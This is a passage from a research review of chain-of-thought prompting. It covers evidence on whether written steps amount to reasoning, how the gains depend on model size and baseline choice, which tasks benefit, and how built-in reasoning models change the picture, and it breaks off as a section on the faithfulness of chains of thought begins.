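The same technique shows how filler differs from written steps. If x = 51 and y = 2x − 21, finding 3y − 79 involves the intermediate values 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. With filler, these values appeared in order from lower to higher layers, as they did when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared right before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to give the model more room for a single pass, while written steps let it start a new pass from each result.

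### Imitation and the "mirage"

Some researchers doubt that written steps amount to reasoning. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that asking for steps constrains the model to imitate the form of solutions in its training data. If so, chains of thought should fail on problems unlike those in the training data, and a model should be able to imitate bad arguments as easily as good ones. The paper's argument is theoretical, and it reports no experiment.

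Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University tested the idea in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in the training data. The tasks applied two operations to short strings of letters. One replaced each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet, and the other shifted the letters' positions. A chain of thought showed the string after each operation.

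The models were perfect on the kinds of problem they had trained on. When the researchers tested a new combination of familiar operations, the share of fully correct chains and answers fell to almost zero. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on longer and shorter ones. A small amount of fine-tuning on the new kind of problem quickly restored accuracy. Zhao's team concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution.

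The experiment is good evidence that a model can produce perfect chains without learning a general method. It is much weaker evidence about large language models, because training on very varied text strongly favors methods that work across tasks. Some of the tests also used an operation that was missing from the training data, so the models had no way to learn what it did. Even small models can sometimes solve problems longer than those they trained on. Feng and colleagues trained one on problems with 1 to 15 operators, and it could handle 18, whereas Zhao's models had trained on only one length.

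Imitation also doesn't rule out the other explanations. A model could imitate a familiar kind of solution and, by writing it out, do the computation it needs. A person who copies the method for long division without understanding it can still get the right answer, because each step does part of the calculation.

### Training on wrong or meaningless steps

Feng and colleagues found that a few mistakes in the training steps did little harm, even though training on bad steps should make a model less accurate if the content of the steps matters. In their arithmetic task, they removed a step and corrupted a token in 30% of the training examples, and a three-layer model still scored above 95%. The other 70% were clean, so the model could probably learn the correct method from them and treat the errors as noise.

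In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained transformers to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm before giving a path through a maze. For some models, they paired each maze with the steps for a different maze. These models found paths about as well as those trained on the right steps, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The steps must therefore have helped in a way that didn't depend on their meaning. The models may have used them as filler.

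Dacheng Li and colleagues got a different result with a large pretrained model in their 2025 study, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on long solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Training on solutions that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points compared with training on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more.

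The two studies can be reconciled. The swapped maze steps were irrelevant, but they were still in a sensible order, and so were the steps in the solutions with wrong answers. In both cases, the models could learn a consistent pattern of steps. Mazes are also a special case, because a model with enough examples can learn the task from the final paths alone. A pretrained model fine-tuned on long solutions mainly has to learn when to plan, check its work or try again, and shuffling the steps destroys that information.

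### Signs of the steps inside the model

If a model only copied the surface of reasoning, its internal states might reflect little more than the words it writes. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the internal states of three models from the Qwen and Gemma families also reflect the type of reasoning step. They had GPT-5 divide correct solutions into passages and label each with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, splitting up the problem or doing arithmetic. They then checked whether a simple classifier could identify the operation from the model's internal states.

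They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a random passage of the right type above a random passage of another type. Guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier using the internal states scored 0.94, compared with 0.85 for the best classifier using only the words and 0.72 for one using only the passage's position in the solution. The words are a strong clue to the type, but the internal states contain more information about it. The labels were imperfect, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 76% of the passages they checked.

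The model's internal representation of a word also depended on the operation the word was part of. When Jeong and colleagues stopped the model from attending to its earlier reasoning, the signal at the start of a new operation changed. So the model was using its previous steps to represent the next one, as the serial explanation requires. A classifier can't show that the model carries out the operation its words describe, and a different kind of test is needed to show whether a particular chain produced a particular answer.

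## How far do the gains depend on model size?

Written steps help only if they are good, and the small models of 2022 mostly wrote poor ones. Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only once a model reaches around 100 billion parameters, and that it hurts most models with fewer than 10 billion. They found that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought.

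### Was the threshold really 100 billion?

The paper's own results on GSM8K only partly support that number (accuracy in percent, gain in points):

| Model | Parameters | Standard prompting | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
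| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

Chain-of-thought prompting already tripled PaLM's accuracy at 62 billion parameters. The GPT-3 results include no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the gain could have started anywhere in that range.

The claim that chain-of-thought prompting harms small models is also weak on this test, because their scores were already close to zero without it. PaLM 8B solved about 11 fewer problems out of 1,319, but it gained 1.5 to 4.3 points on the other four sets of math problems and rose from 55.1% to 75.2% on Sports Understanding. The small GPT-3 models had larger losses. The 6.7-billion-parameter version fell from 13.5% to 3.9% on the one-step problems in SingleOp. Small models often repeated themselves or never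 reached a conclusion, so there was no answer to score.

Wei and colleagues similarly wrote that the ability to handle new symbols in their letter and coin puzzles arises only at 100 billion parameters. Yet PaLM 62B got about 85% on the letter puzzle with two-word names and 96.8% on coin flips.

### What else differed between the models

Size can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 62B scored twice as high as LaMDA 137B on GSM8K with chain of thought. One difference is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) puts it at 2.9 × 10²³ operations for PaLM 62B and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3 175B. These are about equal, although GPT-3 has nearly three times as many parameters.

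On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, PaLM 62B did clearly better than the larger LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B, which did little better than guessing. Wei, Tay and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from having more code and multilingual text in its training data, and from splitting numbers into single digits. They couldn't test each difference separately because retraining the models would have cost too much.

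Instruction tuning is another possible cause. GPT-3 did better than PaLM 540B with ReAct on both HotpotQA and ALFWorld, despite having a third of the parameters. Yao and colleagues suggest this was because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 further to follow instructions.

Comparing models within one family avoids some of these problems. To learn how increasing PaLM's size helped, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter model. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the problem, 18 to a single missing step and 7 to other causes, such as invented facts or repetition. The 540-billion-parameter model fixed a substantial portion of the errors in each category.

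In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the wire to 48 inches and correctly answered 8. In another, four schools each send two basketball teams of five players, with a coach for each team. PaLM 62B counted one coach per school and got 44 people instead of 48.

This suggests that scale improved several skills at once. But the team looked only at problems that PaLM 62B had failed, so a different model could hardly do worse on them. They didn't report how often PaLM 540B failed problems that PaLM 62B had solved. They acknowledge that PaLM 540B also received more training compute.

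### Sudden jumps or all-or-nothing scoring?

Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if large models have it but small models don't, so it can't be predicted by extending the trend from small models. They count a prompting method as emergent if it doesn't help, or hurts performance, until the model is large enough. Their examples include chain of thought on math problems (from 68 billion parameters in LaMDA) and on StrategyQA (from 62 billion in PaLM), as well as zero-shot chain of thought and least-to-most prompting (both at 175 billion in GPT-3).

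Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match gives credit only if all five are right, which happens with probability p⁵:

| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer right |
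|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

According to Quanta Magazine, three researchers found that larger models predicted more and more of the digits in addition problems correctly, but that this steady progress looked like a long failure followed by a sudden success.

A pass mark can have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a hidden score z that rises steadily with model size s:

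z = a log s + b

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if a test reports only whether a quantity z is above some threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 when z crosses the threshold, even if z changes gradually.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that even among small models scoring near chance, the larger ones assigned higher probability to the right answers. They still thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps in performance, since jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct.

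Later experiments found some jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions during training. Accuracy and the probability of the correct option both improved only after the model had become good enough at predicting ordinary text. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random starting points. On sums longer than those in training, the results fell into separate clusters, even with a continuous error score.

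So all-or-nothing scoring explains some apparent jumps but not all of them, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Much of this dispute doesn't matter for chain of thought, though, because its gain is the difference between accuracy with it and accuracy without it, which can rise smoothly and still pass from negative to positive at some size. PaLM's results look consistent with this. Each of the three PaLM models is roughly eight times as large as the one before, and the gain on GSM8K rose by 21 points from the smallest to the middle model and by 19 from the middle to the largest. Three sizes are too few to establish a smooth curve, but they show no sign of a jump at 100 billion parameters.

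### What fine-tuning did for small models

ReAct was even harder for small models than chain of thought. Yao and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt on HotpotQA with PaLM 8B and 62B, and ReAct did worst at both sizes. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning both to reason and to act from a few examples.

They then fine-tuned the same models on 3,000 trajectories that had ended in correct answers. The trajectories came from ReAct prompting, so people didn't have to write them. Fine-tuning moved ReAct from worst to best of the four methods. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM 62B, and the fine-tuned PaLM 62B beat every prompting method on PaLM 540B.

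Fine-tuning on direct answers or chains of thought worked much less well. Yao and colleagues argue that it mostly taught the models to memorise facts, some of them wrong, while fine-tuning on ReAct trajectories taught them to look facts up. The ReAct models also had Wikipedia at test time, so this experiment doesn't show that small models became better at reasoning itself. It does show that a model can learn a method from training even when it fails to pick it up from a prompt.

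Wei, Tay and colleagues report that, with fine-tuning, the scratchpads of 2021 started to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters. That is less than a thousandth of the size at which chain-of-thought prompting started to help.

Researchers now often train small models on reasoning written by larger ones, a form of distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 outputs from its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, most of which contained written reasoning. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters and scored 83.9% on MATH-500, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o. It started from a Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematics, so its score is not due to distillation alone.

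DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model discovers long reasoning for itself. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME contest after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, compared with 47.0% after reinforcement learning alone. The large model was therefore still useful as a source of training examples.

By 2026, models of 8 or 9 billion parameters gained more from chain of thought on GSM8K than PaLM 540B had. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, give the figures for two of them, which appear here beside the small models of 2022:

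| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.9 | 94.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 23.9 | 93.2 |

The newer models needed no exemplars, only "Let's think step by step." Their scores may have been raised by GSM8K problems in their training data. But the models still got about three-quarters of the problems wrong when they had to answer directly, so they hadn't simply memorised the final answers. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B partly on the outputs of larger Qwen models, but this comparison can't separate the effect of this distillation from the effects of better data and longer training.

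Qwen3-8B also has a built-in reasoning mode. On MATH-500 it scored 28.3% with a direct answer, 83.1% with a chain-of-thought prompt and 92.9% in reasoning mode. Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters, scored 36.1%, 88.9% and 97.0%. The smaller model gained slightly more from reasoning than the larger one.

### Two kinds of direct answer

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is measured against a direct answer, which has become hard to get because many models write out their working even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Ariel and colleagues found that only four of 20 published comparisons tried to prevent this, so the direct answers in the other 16 could already contain reasoning.

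They therefore had every model answer the same questions in three ways:

- With chain of thought, the prompt asks the model to think step by step.
- In the requested baseline, the prompt asks for only the final answer, without any working.
- In the forced baseline, the tester also writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens.

The main panel had 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families and had up to 35 billion parameters each. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, though the BIG-Bench Hard results cover only 28 of the 29 models. Because small changes in wording can change scores, the researchers averaged each result over 24 randomly chosen prompt templates. They later added six larger models and Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial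 flagship, with its reasoning mode off.

In the requested baseline, the panel's answers were longer than 16 tokens 43% of the time on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. A long answer may just restate the question, so another language model checked a sample for reasoning. It found a reasoning step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, but in at most 1% of the short answers on any test.

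This reasoning made the answers more accurate. On the MATH-500 questions where models gave a long requested answer, that answer was right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% when they were forced to answer immediately and 46.9% with chain of thought. The requested baseline therefore already included most of the benefit of reasoning.

Ariel and colleagues use a simple formula for the effect. Let w be the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers are about as accurate as chain of thought and short ones about as accurate as forced answers, then

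gain over requested baseline ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced baseline

Qwen4-Max, for example, gave long answers to 79% of 398 MATH-500 questions with numerical answers. Chain of thought raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over the forced baseline but only 2.7 over the requested one. The formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points over the requested baseline, so unrequested reasoning accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two gains.

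The wording of the request also affected how many answers on GSM8K were long. Every answer was long when the prompt had no instruction about showing work, and a third were still long when it included an instruction not to show any working under any circumstances. Accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six wordings tested.

The forced baseline also has a problem, because starting a model's reply can change how it answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote out its working in the requested baseline, yet it scored only 36.2% on MATH-500 there, even with credit for right answers in the wrong format, compared with 50.7% in the forced baseline. Subtracting the forced score therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning for every model.

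### Do larger models still gain more?

Ariel and colleagues looked for the old pattern in eight series of models, each from one developer and one generation. The table shows in how many series the gain rose with size:

| Test | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

On MATH-500, larger models appear to gain more when measured against the requested baseline, but the forced baseline shows no pattern. On BIG-Bench Hard, the evidence that larger models gain more is clearer with the forced baseline. With only eight series, a difference of two or three is modest evidence. The counts also use strict scoring, which marks a right answer wrong if it is in the wrong format, and more than a quarter of the panel's outputs on BIG-Bench Hard broke the format rules. Some of the apparent effect of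 size there could come from larger models following the format better.

GSM8K is now so easy that model size makes little difference to scores with chain of thought. Three models from the Mistral 3 release, with 8.9, 13.9 and 675 billion parameters, scored 94.4%, 95.1% and 96.8% with it. When forced to answer without writing any reasoning, they scored 24.3%, 29.4% and 56.2%. The gain from chain of thought therefore fell from 70 points for the smallest model to 41 for the largest, because the largest could already solve more problems without it. In 2022, the largest models gained most because only they could write chains good enough to help.

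Size also didn't predict how often a model would reason without being asked. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 gave long answers to 41% of requests at 70 billion parameters and 27% at 8 billion, but the largest Mistral model almost never did. Such differences change which models seem to benefit. Ariel and colleagues compared the gains for each pair of models in the panel. Switching the baseline reversed which model gained more in about a fifth of the pairs on each of the three tests, and in 9 of 45 comparisons among the six larger models. Changing the prompt template reversed only 4% to 8%.

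On HotpotQA, which the researchers had held back as a check, switching the baseline also reversed the order of 21% of pairs. But chain of thought added little there, so tiny differences could change the order. The formula with w didn't help, because long answers on HotpotQA are often just long names.

The requested baseline also understated the extra gain that stronger models get from chain of thought. On MATH-500, a model that scored one point higher in the forced baseline tended to gain 1.07 points more from chain of thought. With the requested baseline, the difference was only 0.03 points.

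Errors like these can lead a company to use chain of thought on the wrong models. Suppose a company has the budget to use it on only a third of its models and picks those with the largest gains. If it measured gains against the forced baseline but its other models will answer ordinary requests, it loses about 13 points per chosen model on MATH-500 compared with choosing by the requested baseline. Ariel and colleagues suggest that a company unsure which baseline applies should split its trial evenly between the two.

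### What happens to the older claims

Chain of thought now rarely hurts the smallest models. Ariel and colleagues found that the smallest model lost accuracy in at most three of the eight series, whichever test and baseline they used. All 29 models they tested had far fewer than 100 billion parameters, yet the median gain on GSM8K was 50 points over the requested baseline and 59 over the forced one.

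Unrequested reasoning probably doesn't explain the pattern that Wei and colleagues saw in 2022. Their baseline used exemplars that contained only answers, which make a model much less likely to write anything else. When Ariel and colleagues put five such exemplars before GSM8K questions, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The original size results were therefore probably sound for the models of the time, but they don't establish a general rule about parameter counts.

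Changing the baseline reversed the effect of the same five exemplars on GSM8K accuracy. They lowered accuracy by 5.7 points in the requested baseline, where they stopped models from reasoning, but raised it by 2.9 points in the forced baseline, where models did not reason even without them.

More recent claims are more exposed to this problem. A 2025 report by Lennart Meincke and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helps most with models that don't reason unprompted, which are often older or smaller. The researchers got direct answers by asking for them, so models that reason anyway were bound to show smaller gains. That doesn't make the finding wrong. Qwen4-Max's 2.7 points is the relevant number for a user deciding whether to add "Let's think step by step" to a request, but the 16.0 points is a better estimate of how much the written reasoning helps.

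The choice of baseline will be harder to avoid with the newest models. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch reasoning off, so a tester can get a direct answer only by asking for one or by writing the beginning of the answer for the model.

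## On which tasks and models does asking for reasoning still help?

The gain from chain of thought now depends heavily on the kind of task. Across the 29 models that Ariel and colleagues tested, the median gain on HotpotQA was only 0.7 points, far less than on GSM8K, although HotpotQA questions also take more than one step to answer.

### Mostly mathematics and symbols

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found a similar split in earlier research. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all. The average gains were:

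| Type of task | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits naturally into a formal system that people agree on, as 12 × 4 does. One question that doesn't fit, from CommonsenseQA, asks where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day.

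Researchers tend to publish on tasks where their methods work, so the team also ran its own tests on 14 models and 20 datasets. Chain of thought raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. It made little or no difference on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension, and it didn't help overall on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

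On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, up to 95% of the gain from asking for reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. This is good evidence that calculation matters, but it's less useful for choosing a prompt, because the equals sign may appear only after the model has started reasoning.

Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out, and found that chain of thought helped mainly with the second. Results improved further when the model wrote the plan and a symbolic solver executed it, much as they did when PAL passed the arithmetic to Python. So a tool can do better than written steps on many of the tasks where those steps help most.

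These results are for models from 2024 or earlier, but the type of task still matters. Compared with asking for the answer, a chain-of-thought prompt raised Qwen4-Max's score with reasoning mode off by 8.0 points on BIG-Bench Hard but only 1.4 on GSM8K. The gain on GSM8K was smaller partly because the model already gave long answers to 76% of its questions without being told to reason, compared with 39% on BIG-Bench Hard.

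### Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether chain-of-thought prompting makes models perform worse on tasks where psychologists had already found that verbal thinking makes people perform worse. They adapted six psychology experiments and found clear harm in three.

In the first, the model sees 15 made-up words that follow a hidden set of rules and judges whether a new word follows them too. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first. Guessing would give 50%. Seven of the eight models tested with both prompts got worse. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved by a statistically insignificant 1.8 points.

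In the paper, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on this task, 36.3 points below GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%). These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. But GPT-4o scored only about 62.5% with chain of thought, apparently on the same questions, so reasoning probably explains most of it.

The second task was to pick out a face from five candidates who all fitted the same verbal description, down to hair type and eye color, so the small differences between them were hard to capture in words. All six models did worse with chain of thought, though one model's drop could easily be chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

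In the third task, the model learned labels for ten vehicles by guessing and getting feedback, going through the list up to 15 times. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique color identified it. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when answering directly and 12.5 with chain of thought. When reasoning, it seems to have kept returning to the 80% rule, even though its context already contained every correct answer.

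Results on the other three tasks varied by model. When models judged whether two statements contradict each other, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of questions but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. Liu and colleagues reported no negative effects on these three tasks in the 2024 version of their paper, but called the effects mixed in the 2025 version, which fits their numbers better. Human psychology can therefore help identify where reasoning might do harm, but it doesn't predict this reliably.

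Later reasoning models still have some of the problem. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that chain of thought did relatively badly with in-context learning because the model's weak explicit inferences added noise. Models with long reasoning didn't fully overcome this, despite using more computation. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some other kinds, including questions that invite a naive mistake about physics, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer.

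*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models tended to fail more when they reasoned longer on questions about what other people believe or intend. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the extra reasoning contributed to the failures. The correlation alone would be weak evidence for this, since harder questions would produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Models did best with a moderate amount of reasoning that they adapted to the question.

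### Problems larger than the exemplars

Even on symbolic tasks, chain-of-thought prompting can fail when a problem gets long. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about rearranging blocks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn.

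The exemplars showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems had 3 to 20. These are the accuracies, in percent, over 261 problems:

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Reasoning that suits any planning problem | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Reasoning that suits any Blocksworld problem | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
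| Reasoning that suits only this kind of stacking | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

Accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew, whichever prompt was used. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns in the exemplars instead of learning a general procedure. The failure on larger problems is a stronger finding than their claim that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near the improvement from 3.8% to 59.3%. Their own numbers don't support that claim, since the prompt for any Blocksworld problem took GPT-4 to 51.3% and beat the narrower prompt on Claude 3 Opus.

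GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on coin-flip puzzles stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps. Its accuracy dropped much sooner as last-letter puzzles got longer, although its answers still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number.

Stechly and colleagues also tested long arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers. GPT-4-Turbo failed on these even though it solved all 118 possible one-step problems, so they argue that accumulating errors can't be the cause. That goes too far, because the model also has to find the right operation and copy the rest of the expression correctly, and mistakes there could accumulate even if its arithmetic is perfect.

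All three models date from 2023 or early 2024, and none was a reasoning model. The results are evidence of how far a few exemplars can teach a procedure, but they don't measure what models trained on long reasoning can now do.

### How reasoning became a trained habit

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, after using reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. This training works well for mathematics and programming because a program can check the results. If the model gets more answers right when it plans and checks its work, it learns to do both without being prompted to.

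OpenAI published few details, but DeepSeek described its own method in January 2025. It trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from a pretrained model without any worked solutions. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and in the required format. During training, the model's responses grew longer and its score on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek still used a short template to tell the model to reason before answering, as in chain-of-thought prompting, but the template didn't include a method for solving the problems.

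By late 2026, users often couldn't turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request to either model returns an error if it tries to disable thinking or supplies the start of the model's reply. The second restriction rules out the forced baseline that Ariel and colleagues used. The open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 also always reason, according to the hosting company Tinfoil.

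Other models still let developers turn reasoning off. OpenAI lets them set the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 to "none", and Anthropic lets them turn off thinking in Claude Sonnet 5. Even when thinking cannot be turned off, a model may answer an easy question without it.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that as reasoning models reason for longer, their accuracy often rises and then falls. On trivial problems, they can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for a marginal gain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable, presumably because they can do more in each step.

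### What the phrase adds to a model that already reasons

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (June 2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues measured how "Think step by step" affects both kinds of model. They asked each GPQA Diamond question 25 times with an instruction to think in steps, 25 times with an instruction to give only the answer, and 25 times with neither instruction.

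The phrase raised the average accuracy of the five ordinary models compared with asking for only the answer. The gains ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance, to 13.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Meincke and colleagues describe the average improvement as small, but a gain of 13.5 points is not small. The phrase made much less difference compared with giving no instruction, because many of the models reasoned even without one.

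The answers also became more variable. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right all 25 times fell by 17.2 points, while for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it rose by 10.1. Average accuracy can go up while this stricter measure goes down. If reasoning lowers a model's accuracy on a question from 100% to 95%, its chance of answering correctly all 25 times falls from 100% to about 28% (0.95²⁵). This matters to a company that needs a question answered correctly every time.

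Among reasoning models, the gains were negligible for o3-mini (2.9 points) and o4-mini (3.1 points), and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3 points. Responses took 20% to 80% longer, or about 10 to 20 extra seconds. These models reasoned with either prompt, so the result shows that the phrase adds little to built-in reasoning, not that reasoning has stopped helping. The study covers only one set of multiple-choice science questions.

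In a 2026 study by Preet and colleagues, listed in Ariel and colleagues' review of published claims, prompting techniques gave small gains, while switching on a model's reasoning raised accuracy by 2.1 to 12.7 points, depending on the model.

### Do better exemplars help?

Cheng and colleagues found that the 2022 exemplars gave recent strong models no benefit beyond an instruction to reason. Those exemplars may have been too simple to help, so the team replaced them with solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1.

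These exemplars usually worked better than the old ones but rarely better than using none. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B on MATH, which did slightly better with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max than with none. Choosing exemplars by similarity, variety or complexity also made little difference. The best of these methods occasionally beat zero-shot prompting on GSM8K, by about 0.2 points.

Exemplars did help some weaker models. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters benefited, but the 3-billion-parameter version and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion did not. Some larger but older models also benefited, so a model's general ability seems to matter more than its size.

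Exemplars can make reasoning models perform worse. DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompting consistently degraded DeepSeek-R1's performance and recommended describing the problem directly. This may not hold for every model. In *Prompting best practices*, its current guide for developers, Anthropic recommends a few well-chosen examples to improve accuracy and consistency, and says that worked examples also shape how Claude reasons about similar problems.

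The guide gives no measurements for this advice, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled test. The advice also covers much more than mathematics, the only subject Cheng and colleagues tested. An example that doesn't help a model with algebra can still be the easiest way to show it how a company wants its reports to look.

### When to ask for steps, and when not to

Asking for steps helps most when the model isn't already reasoning and the task involves calculation, symbols or a series of logical deductions. Anthropic now treats such prompts as a fallback for when thinking is off. It warns that some of its models may decline to write out their reasoning, and recommends relying on built-in thinking in that case. For tasks that are mostly calculation, letting the model run code may work better than a longer chain of reasoning.

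According to Anthropic, a general request such as "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a step-by-step plan written by a person. Splitting a task into separate prompts, as least-to-most prompting does, is still useful when someone needs to inspect the intermediate results or enforce the order of the steps.

Exemplars are worth trying with a small or older model, in an unfamiliar environment such as a text game, or when the answer has to follow a particular format. They should be as long and varied as the real problems, because models may not generalize from short examples to long problems. With a strong reasoning model, it makes sense to start without exemplars and add them only if they improve results on a sample of real tasks.

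For simple factual questions, many common-sense questions, and judgments that depend on a pattern or an image, a user may not need to ask for either reasoning or a bare answer. If the model already answers well directly, reasoning mainly adds cost and sometimes lowers accuracy. But telling an ordinary model to give only the answer can make it do worse on a harder question, because it suppresses reasoning the model would have done unasked, so leaving out both instructions is often safer.

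On a model that always reasons, the effort setting controls the amount of reasoning better than the prompt does. Anthropic found that an instruction to answer without deliberating didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above, although it had usually worked on Claude Fable 5.1. The company advises developers to delete such instructions and lower the effort level instead.

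## Does a prompted chain of thought show what drove the answer?

A chain of thought can make an answer more accurate without explaining how the model reached it, but researchers often treat it as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the chain being a true account of the model's reasoning. This was the case for 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

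### Faithful, plausible and correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, distinguishes the faithfulness of written reasoning, meaning how accurately it reflects what produced the answer, from its plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it.

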